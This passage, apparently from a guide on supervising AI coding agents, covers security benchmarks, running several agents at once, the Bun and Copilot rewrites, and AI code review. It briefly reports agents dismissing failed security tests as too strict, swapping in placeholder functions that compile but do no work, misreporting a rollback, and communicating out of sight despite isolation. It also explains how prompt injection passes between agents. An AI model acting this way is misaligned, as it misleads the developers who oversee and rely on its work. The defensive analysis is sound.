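| Type of flaw | What can go wrong | Working and secure, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it | 34.3% |
| Files and paths | An uploaded file ends up outside its folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | An outsider's text runs as a command | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | Loading a data file triggers an attacker's instructions | 19.0% |
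| Access control | Someone does what only others should be able to do | 18.3% |
| Input validation | The program accepts a value it should reject | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | An outsider makes the server contact an address of their choice | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | The program reveals data it should withhold | 0.7% |

According to the researchers, agents avoid a flaw when preventing it is part of writing good code, as with checking that a list is long enough before reading from it. The types of flaw near the bottom depend on a policy that nobody gave the agent, such as a rule about which details a page may reveal.

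If so, telling the agent about security should help, and it partly did. The researchers repeated the test on four models with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of results that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 points for two others, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of working code barely changed. Adding the sentence takes almost no effort, so developers have little reason to leave it out. However, results for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the worst. The researchers didn't test specific rules like the clinic's, which seem more likely to help with those two flaws.

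Two other tests from 2026 gave similar results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best combination of agent and model on SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 tasks in C and C++, was correct and secure 23.8% of the time. In July, Ilya Kabanov tested four models on 200 tasks. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to test for (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for Kabanov's study but said it had not influenced the conclusions.

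Wu, Ge and colleagues looked for difficult cases, favouring flaws whose repair had touched many files and lines in a large project, so these percentages are not rates for everyday code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a much lower figure for ordinary files. In a study of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, a scan found at least one weakness in 12.1%. That figure excludes flaws the scan couldn't recognise.

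The benchmarks don't show that agents are worse than people. Every task in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* comes from a project whose developers had shipped the flaw it tests for, so the original code would score zero. A fair comparison would give the same task descriptions to programmers who had never seen the projects, and the researchers didn't do that.

Existing flaws may also make new ones more likely. In the benchmark, agents wrote secure code at least as often when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in one function. The researchers suggest that the code around the missing part leads an agent to repeat the original mistake. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that each vulnerability could become a template for others. At the clinic, an agent that built a test results page by copying the appointments page would leave out the same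 check.

### What Veracode's tests show since 2025

The often-repeated claim that nearly half of AI-written code is insecure comes from Veracode (2025). Veracode, which sells code scanners, gives models short programming tasks without mentioning security, then runs its own static analysis on the results. In July 2025, it found flaws in 45% of cases.

The average pass rate on Veracode's security test was still 56% in July 2026, according to the company's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). It reached 62% in October 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol shared first place with 73%. Veracode (2026) announced that this broke a previous record of 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% in Veracode's October 2025 tests. The best score therefore rose by one percentage point in a year, which is less than one task if the test still has 80 tasks, as it did in October 2025.

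The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so newer models may have raised the average without any one model improving. The results by type of flaw have hardly changed. The 2025 column comes from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*.

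| Type of flaw | 2025 report | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% | 12.6% |

The equally weighted average of the four types rose about one point, from 49% in July 2026 to 50% in October, while Veracode's overall figure rose six points. Veracode hasn't explained the difference.

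The models improved noticeably only at avoiding cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in another visitor's browser. Vonk notes that the repair is usually the same, because the programmer only has to choose a function that treats the visitor's text as plain text. The models have made no progress on log injection, in which an attacker's text reaches the software's activity log unfiltered and can add false entries. Preventing it requires following data through several parts of the program. Vonk now traces the data by hand for every change that accepts outside input, and writes a one-line comment wherever the code departs from the safe pattern.

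Veracode benefits if developers believe AI-written code needs scanning, and it doesn't report how people perform on the same tasks. Its figures are more useful for showing which flaws persist than for comparing AI with people.

### Whether people write safer code

The best-known experiment on this question, a Stanford study published in 2023 by Perry and colleagues, predates coding agents. It found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more confident that it was secure (The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026)). The comparison was fair because both groups did the same tasks, but the assistants were much weaker than today's. Kraishan notes that another user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, reached partly conflicting conclusions. The finding about confidence has held up better. In the 2026 experiment by Dissanayake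 and colleagues, many participants who missed a hidden defect in an agent's code were highly confident in their verdict.

Kraishan compared pull requests that agents and people submitted to real projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Security warning signs appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Agents were also less likely to leave a password or key in the code (0.9% against 2.2%). Among the agents, the rate of warning signs ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose typical pull request was several times larger than the others'.

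This comparison is fairer than most because the human changes came from projects that also used agents, over the same months. It is still uneven, because most of the agents' pull requests in the dataset came from other projects, and developers may have given agents the simpler work. Kraishan's patterns also can't detect a missing access check, so the clinic's appointments page would have counted as clean.

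Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, controlled the task more closely. They collected 787,562 functions that people had written and asked AI models to write each one again from its description. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security warnings, and more serious ones. In C, people's code had more of the most serious warnings. The models had only the descriptions, whereas the human versions came from real projects and may have had years of corrections. Most of the models were also old by 2026. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks chosen because they tend to cause problems, and about a third of its answers raised security warnings.

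It isn't clear whether agents or people write safer code, and the answer probably depends on the language, the agent and the type of flaw. Chen and Stratton found that firms wrote 44% more lines of code after adopting agents. Even if the number of flaws per line stayed the same, these firms would have 44% more flaws to find.

### AI tools that look for vulnerabilities

AI can help find security flaws. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, helped develop the format of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, Cappos said that AI tools had found and repaired complex vulnerabilities better than expected, but he called many AI-written bug reports "a lot of junk".

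Someone has to check whether reported vulnerabilities are real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. According to the security firm SRLabs, they stopped in January 2026 to reduce the number of poor reports and the work of checking them.

People may find more flaws by using a second model. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the best of six models wrote secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks. At least one model did so for 198 tasks, and none did for the other 252. Combining the models could therefore produce secure code for at most 198 tasks, and only if someone could tell which of the six answers was secure.

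An agent can also find a security problem and decide not to fix it. Security experts who examined failed attempts from the benchmark found that Kimi K3's own tests had sometimes revealed a problem, which the model dismissed because "the test is too strict". A developer should therefore ask an agent which warnings it ignored and why.

A good way to check a report is to ask for a test that carries out the attack. For the clinic, the test would log in as Ben and try to open Anna's appointment. The attempt should succeed before the repair and fail afterwards, while the ordinary tests pass both times. Wu, Ge and colleagues judged their own security tests by the same standard. The ordinary tests matter because an agent could stop the attack by blocking everyone, including receptionists.

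Even when the tool is right, someone at the clinic still has to decide who may see an appointment, whether to take the page offline until it is fixed, and whether to tell patients that others may have read their records.

### What official guidance asks for

In a March 2026 blog post, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI-generated code currently presents "intolerable risks" for many organisations (ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*). It expects companies to build more of their own software as AI makes this cheaper. According to The Record, the NCSC is concerned that some will deploy vulnerable systems because the people behind them are too tolerant of the risks.

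The NCSC doesn't want organisations to avoid AI-written code altogether. Its head, Richard Horne, described software written by hand as "consistently vulnerable" and called the chance to change that a "huge opportunity". He warned that software produced without human review could spread vulnerabilities, and asked for AI tools designed and trained from the outset not to introduce any (Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*). This places more responsibility on toolmakers than Lovable accepted in 2025.

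The test results suggest that a team that can't review every change should have a person first read those that affect who can see or change data, what a page or message reveals, and which outside addresses the software contacts. Agents did worst in these areas when nobody gave them the rules, and either a reminder to write secure code helped least there or scanners lack the information to judge. At the clinic, a reviewer would read all three lines of the appointments page before checking the colour of its buttons.

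## Supervising several agents at once

A developer who is waiting for one agent can start another. One participant in the study by Park and colleagues filled the wait with "another round of planning and instructing". Agents running at the same time can interfere with each other, and they all need the same person's attention.

### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest way to use several agents is to give each one a separate task. At the clinic, one agent could fix the reminder emails while another adds the cancellation fee, and the developer would get two unrelated pull requests. Microsoft tried this on a large scale in the repository for .NET, its programming platform, after GitHub's cloud-based agent became available in May 2025. A human maintainer requested each change, and the project merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests (61%).

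In a planner-worker setup, one agent splits a large task into parts, gives them to other agents and combines the results. The developer deals mostly with the planner. This saves effort, but the agents writing the code work from the planner's interpretation of the request.

In a chain of specialist agents, each one does one step and passes the work on. One developer on Reddit had an "Advisor" agent check the "Implementer" agent's code and send it back until it found nothing left to fix.

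Long runs combine these arrangements and keep dozens of agents working for hours or days. Tibo Sottiaux, the head of OpenAI's Codex, said on a podcast that 100 agents sometimes contribute to one project there over a weekend, according to Long Yue's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Nobody can watch that many agents, so the supervisor mostly works on their instructions, their limits and the checks their work must pass.

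### Separate copies and what happens when they merge

Two agents that edit the same folder can overwrite each other's work. Branches and worktrees, two features of Git, the program most projects use to record changes, help avoid this. A branch is a separate line of changes that does not change the main version. A worktree is an extra folder that holds the files of one branch, so each agent can edit and test its own copy.

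When an agent finishes, the developer merges its branch into the main version. If two branches changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict and someone has to choose which version to keep. If they changed different files, Git combines them automatically, even if the resulting code doesn't work.

Suppose the clinic's price-lookup function returns prices in pence. One agent changes it to return pounds and updates all the code that uses it. Meanwhile, a second agent, working from the older copy, adds a page that looks up the price, divides it by 100 to get pounds, and asks the patient for half as a deposit. Both branches pass their tests, and Git finds no conflict. But after the merge, the page divides a £60 price by 100 and asks for a deposit of 30 pence instead of £30.

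Reading the two diffs separately probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each is correct for the version it started from. The team has to run the tests on the merged version, and at least one test has to use the real price lookup. Some code-hosting services offer a merge queue, which automatically tests each change together with the ones ahead of it. The developer can also avoid giving two agents tasks that depend on the same function. This gets harder as the number of agents grows, since 5 agents make 10 pairs whose changes might clash and 64 make 2,016.

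Worktrees only separate files. Agents in different worktrees may still use the same test database, passwords and disk.

### Failures that take more than one agent

| What goes wrong | Example at the clinic | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes work alone but fail together | The deposit page asks for 30 pence | Test and review the merged version |
| A wrong assumption passes from agent to agent | The planner tells every worker that prices are in pounds | A person approves the plan before the planner divides the work |
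| Untrusted text passes from agent to agent | One agent summarises a message with hidden instructions, and another acts on the summary | Give each agent narrow permissions |
| Agents share credentials | An agent that only writes tests can delete the live database | Give each agent its own identity and access |
| Nobody knows which agent did what | Every action appears under the developer's name | Log each action with the agent that took it |

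A person should also decide when to release the result, in case the other checks have missed something.

A wrong assumption is hard to notice when several agents share it, because their agreement can look like confirmation. If the plan wrongly specifies pounds, and one worker writes the fee code while another writes its tests, both will use pounds and the tests will pass. A third agent that reads the same plan may approve the result. Checking the plan before approving it takes a few minutes, and it is the developer's last chance to correct the mistake in only one place.

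Prompt injection can also affect an agent that never reads outside material. Suppose one agent reads patients' messages but has no passwords, while another has the database password but reads only the first agent's summaries. Each looks safe alone, but an attacker who misleads the first agent may be able to steer the second through a summary. The developer should therefore treat anything written by an agent that reads outside material as untrusted too. Limiting what the first agent can pass on also helps, for example to an appointment number and a choice from a fixed list of problems. Agents may also communicate in ways nobody intended, and METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had done so.

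If five agents share one access token and one of them does something wrong, the clinic can't withdraw that agent's access without stopping the other four, and the service's own records can't show which agent acted. Giving each agent a separate identity solves both problems. The tools should log the agents' actions, because an agent can be wrong about its own work, as Replit's agent was about the rollback.

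### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers faced a similar question about robots. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can control at the same time. A common way to estimate it is:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, a developer can supervise five agents. While one works, the developer gives 5 minutes to each of the other four.

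| Attention per agent, after 20 unattended minutes | Fan-out | Most tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 agents | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 3 agents | 6 |
| 20 minutes | 2 agents | 3 |

The last column assumes each task needs attention once and depends only on attention time. If the agents in the first row worked twice as fast, fan-out would fall from five to three, but the developer could still finish at most 12 tasks an hour. Starting more agents doesn't help a developer who already spends the whole hour checking their work.

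The formula also assumes that an agent gets attention as soon as it needs it. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studied people controlling several drones, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, may need a moment to remember what this one was doing, or may not have noticed that it needs help. In a simple version, waiting time is added to attention time:

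fan-out = unattended time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 unattended minutes, 5 minutes of attention and 5 minutes of waiting, fan-out drops from five agents to three.

Some developers use software to notice problems sooner. One Reddit user in Park and colleagues' data had some agents watch for others that were "hung or stuck in place" and help them. Another built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex. If anything unusual happens, the relay freezes and alerts the developer.

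Even with waiting time, fan-out leaves out a lot of the work of supervising coding agents:

- The tasks may depend on each other, so someone also has to check the merged result.
- A longer run often leaves more to review. If an agent works for 40 minutes instead of 20 but then needs 10 minutes of attention instead of 5, fan-out is still five.
- Agents don't finish at regular intervals. Five agents that need 5 minutes each take up the whole 25-minute cycle, so one difficult review delays all the others.
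- The formula ignores how good the attention is. A developer who starts skimming and cuts each review from 10 minutes to 5 raises fan-out from three to five, even if more bugs get through.

Fan-out is therefore better as an upper limit than as a target.

### The load on the supervisor

Surveys show that developers find supervising several agents demanding, but they don't show how many agents one person can handle. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, conducted in August and September 2026, 58% of respondents said that tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was very or extremely demanding. Someone with a single agent and a large diff could have given the same answer. In the same survey, 91% of respondents used at least two coding tools, though not necessarily at the same time.

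A heavier load may also make people less careful. Of the ten supervision activities in the survey, only two were clearly linked to approving code that the developer didn't fully understand: monitoring agents while doing other tasks, and handling approval requests and other interruptions.

Both links were weak, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The "other tasks" need not have involved agents. Developers who felt more strain from monitoring while doing other tasks were also more likely to say that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working, and this link was stronger (0.37).

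Even so, half of the respondents said that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. A manager who sees only the reduced workload may give a developer more agents than the developer can supervise.

### How one engineer supervised the port of Bun

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used up to about 64 agents at a time to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, and many of its bugs were memory mistakes that Rust's compiler can catch.

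The port took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of AI use. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release Claude model for much of the work, so this is not a neutral account. But it is unusually detailed about the supervision:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out when the program should free each piece of memory. Sumner read over the resulting documents.
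2. The agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. They translated the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections.
4. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, with the work divided by section of the program.
5. They worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.
6. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand and merged the change.

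About two minutes into step 3, the agents began interfering with each other's work because they shared a folder. One ran a Git command that sets aside all unfinished work in the folder, another ran the command that brings it back, and a third ran one that discards it. Giving each agent its own worktree would have filled the disk, so Sumner spread the 64 agents over four worktrees and told them not to use those commands.

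Some tests in the suite start about 10,000 processes or use up the machine's network connections. Instructions were not enough to isolate these tests, so Sumner had the operating system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The agents also misread Sumner's request to get every section to compile, and replaced some functions with placeholders that compiled but didn't do the work. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, rather than repairing the placeholders by hand. The problem stopped within a few hours.

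The merged change added 1,009,272 lines in 11 days, or about 64 lines a minute, day and night, so nobody could have read all the code in that time. Sumner read many of the files beside the originals and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. Much of the human review therefore covered the process rather than individual lines.

### What Bun's tests made possible

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that such tests can serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program has to pass. The tests described what Bun already did, so they didn't depend on the agents' assumptions about the new code. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them.

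The tests also gave the agents a list of work with a clear end. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Without the suite, someone would have had to find those failures and decide when each was fixed.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in something that used to work. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a value and also added a file to a list. In Zig, the whole line always runs, but the equivalent Rust line ran only in the developers' test builds and was left out of the version that users receive.

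Another regression shows how an assumption can pass from one phase of work to the next. An agent used 64 as a placeholder and left a comment saying a later phase would replace it, but none did. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. A search for unfinished placeholders before the merge might have caught the mistake.

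Sumner's team fixed all 19, and the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. The team first offered the merged code as a test version rather than releasing it to everyone. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up software that continually feeds unusual input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. An AI agent proposes repairs for the bugs this finds, and people review its repairs.

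Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, published a critical reply the next day (*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, 2026) and reportedly questioned whether the tests were enough evidence. The regressions support that doubt to some extent. A test suite can only show that the new program matches the old one in the cases someone thought to test.

### GitHub's more gradual rewrite

GitHub used agents to move its Copilot runtime, the program that runs the model's tools and sessions, from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the rewrite wasn't practical before agents.

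| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines by July 2026 | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| How the code was merged | All at once | In 128 pull requests |
| Human review | Sumner read part of the code and supervised the reviewing agents | Teammates reviewed the work |
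| Automated checks | An existing suite that could test both versions | Automated tests during the migration |

GitHub promoted its port of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the port, but teammates reviewed it and built the connections to other software. No person read all 800,000 lines, though. Divided evenly among the pull requests, that is about 6,250 lines each, far too many for a quick line-by-line review.

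According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub kept releasing new versions during the migration, with old and new code running together. If something breaks after one of 128 changes, the team has much less code to search than after a single change of a million lines. Sumner chose to replace everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two versions, which someone has to remove later.

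Another advantage of an 11-day port is that it leaves developers little time to add features to the old program. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites often overrun because of such additions, which someone then has to add to the new program too.

Large rewrites are becoming more common, and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) also lists Shopify's mobile apps and X's website. But rewrites suit large groups of agents unusually well, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. The clinic's cancellation fee has no old version to compare with, so 64 agents could each write it differently, and someone at the clinic would still have to decide what a patient should pay.

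## Using AI to review AI-written code

During the Bun port, agents reviewed code that other agents wrote, and many teams now use AI reviewers for everyday changes. This can reduce the work of human reviewers, but only if the AI reviewer catches defects that the coding agent missed.

### What an AI reviewer reads and returns

An AI reviewer is usually a coding agent with different instructions. It receives the diff, the pull request's title and description, and a copy of the project. Some teams also give it the original request and the project's rules. It can open and search other files and, in many setups, run the code. It returns a list of findings, usually with the most serious first, or a pass-or-fail verdict.

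The team decides how much power the AI reviewer has. If it only comments, a person still decides whether to merge the change. If it can block changes, every false alarm holds up good code until someone overrules it. If its approval is enough to merge a change, any defect it misses goes into the shared code.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, published in October 2026, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the rest. An AI reviewer succeeded if one of its first five comments described the bug.

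Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a Claude model about five months older. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from a large company's private projects, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff alone. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells AI code review.

The AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some accepted what the code's author had written. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both wrongly claimed that a condition worked as intended, and every model accepted the claim. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the clinic's 40-pence cancellation fee.

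*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower detection rate. The best AI reviewers it tested caught about a third of known defects, though they used older models such as GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1%, though AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that judges an AI reviewer by how sensible its comments sound could therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

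### False alarms and ignored comments

Neither of these studies shows how often an AI reviewer would block good code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the project's original tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones. At low effort, it accepted 67% of the wrong ones.

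For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose product includes an AI reviewer that can block changes, but these results do little to promote it.

Even a 6% false-alarm rate matters, because most changes are correct. By Shen and colleagues' count, about 167 of every 1,000 Django changes that pass the original tests are wrong. Applying the high-effort rates gives:

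| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 91 | 76 | 167 |
| Correct changes | 48 | 785 | 833 |
| Total | 139 | 861 | 1,000 |

About a third of the rejections would be false alarms. Of the accepted changes, 9% would still be wrong, compared with 17% if nobody reviewed them.

Developers leave many AI review comments unused. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which developers accepted only a minority of CodeRabbit's suggestions and adopted AI suggestions far less often than human ones. Part of the reason may be that AI reviewers make more suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counted 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 25,673 from people.

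Duma and colleagues cite a study of over 22,000 AI review comments, in which comments with a concrete code suggestion were more likely to lead to a change. At Jellyfish, 18 engineers who began using Cursor's AI reviewer in June 2025 gave its 1,371 comments 282 thumbs up and 70 thumbs down. Most comments got no reaction, though engineers may have acted on some of them.

### Using more than one reviewer

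Park and colleagues found that developers on Reddit handed review to agents more than any other part of supervision. Some used models from different providers as reviewers because each model has "its own biases and blindspots". One developer ran separate passes for security and data loss, missing tests, and needless complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice. A loop that runs until the reviewer reports no problems, like the one between the "Advisor" and "Implementer" agents, can still leave defects that the reviewer can't detect.

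*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* compared several set-ups built around GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below average its results for bugs people found before and after the merge.

| Set-up | Bugs described in the first five comments | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57% | $1.80 |
| One review, with a prompt asking for more comprehensive findings | 63% | $1.60 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 61% | $6.30 |
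| Three reviews by different models, combined | 60% | $6.20 |
| One agent that divides the review among others | 58% | $6.40 |

Changing the prompt worked better than adding reviewers and cost far less. Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the new prompt, so a team should retest its set-up when it changes models. Using different models as reviewers was no better than using the same model three times, though the agent that combined the reviews may have dropped some good findings.

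### Why reviewers miss the same defects

A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose that the agent writing the clinic's code and the agent reviewing it each miss 20% of serious defects. The share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of defects each agent misses, 0.2, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both agents always miss the same defects. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots.

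| Correlation | Defects both miss | Share of the author's missed defects that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. With a correlation of 0.5, it catches only 40% of the defects left in the code because the author has already avoided many of the ones the reviewer is good at finding.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured this kind of overlap with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of them code. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, found 56 errors in one review, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses works out to about 0.31.

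One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so the mixed pair may have done better only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

Using a different model as the reviewer also doesn't help when neither model knows the rule that the code breaks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports an experiment in which four AI reviewers looked for bugs that broke specialist rules. Gemini always noticed that the code had swapped two aircraft fuel reserves, and the other three never did. None of the four noticed code that broke a rule about the order of medical diagnoses.

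In the experiment, tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, but the tests' author already knew what the bugs were. At the clinic, adding "the database stores prices in pence" to the project's rules would probably help an AI reviewer more than a second opinion from another model would.

### Do models favour their own code?

A model might also be too lenient with code it wrote. In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

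In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, then the same model or the other one reviewed it. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but not run it.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
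| Codex | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Claude fixed 26 of Codex's 33 wrong solutions but only three of its own ten. Codex also fixed only three of Claude's ten, so the gap may be because those problems were the hardest, not because Claude was lenient with itself. In Song's experiment, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 at reviewing Claude's code, on a score combining errors found and false alarms. These results don't show that models favour their own code, though neither study was designed to separate favouritism from ability.

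Having a different model review code can make the code worse. In Xiang and colleagues' results, Codex broke 13 of Claude's correct solutions, so a developer who adds a weaker model for an independent review should let it comment on the code but not edit it.

### How widely teams use AI review

In the LeadDev survey reported by Kerner in November 2026, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. But AI review has mostly not replaced human review. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. People also did most of the reviewing at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

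AI review is less common in GitHub's public projects. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and found AI reviews on 8.8% of them. The product that wrote the code reviewed 208,145 of these pull requests, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Both figures exclude AI tools that leave no recognisable trace.

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) repeats GitHub's figure that more than one in five code reviews on the site involve an agent. This figure excludes the many pull requests that nobody reviews.

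### Letting AI approve routine changes

The case for AI approval is stronger if human approval involves little reading, because an AI reviewer that finds some of the bugs is better than a person who approves a change without reading it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. By June 2026, human reviewers left 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The rate for other changes had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 level.

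CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that the company releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review need a person to review their changes until their record improves. CodeRabbit sells AI review, but its policy does give it a way to notice when the system is failing.

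The main argument against relying on AI approval is that AI reviewers miss defects. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide what to merge. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* accepts approval by AI alone only for narrow changes with minor consequences. An AI reviewer that can approve changes is also a target for prompt injection, since an outside contributor could hide instructions in a pull request.

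Someone also has to decide which changes are routine. Osmani suggests asking what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be used and how many people need to understand it. Many teams can't yet make these decisions reliably. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach live use. Without that record, a team can't tell whether AI approval is working.

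The evidence supports letting AI approve changes that are easy to undo and would do little harm if wrong, such as rewording the clinic's help page. A person should still approve changes to payments, access rights and the database structure, and check a sample of what the AI approved.

### What a person adds after an AI review

People catch some of the bugs that AI reviewers miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, adding the original human reviewers' findings to Claude Opus 5's raised the share of bugs caught from 71.9% to 82.1%. The correlation between their misses works out at about 0.17, lower than the 0.31 between two models in Song's experiment, though the studies used different material. People did relatively better on problems that make code hard to maintain, and AI reviewers on severe bugs and reliability.

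An AI review can also distract the person who reads it. The same paper cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew experienced developers' attention to particular parts of the code. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. It may help to read the diff before opening the AI's comments.

A person can then concentrate on questions the AI reviewer lacked the information to answer. For the clinic's cancellation fee, the person would ask whether patients who cancel because they are in hospital should pay it, and whether the receptionists have a way to waive it.

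## How beginners and experienced developers supervise differently

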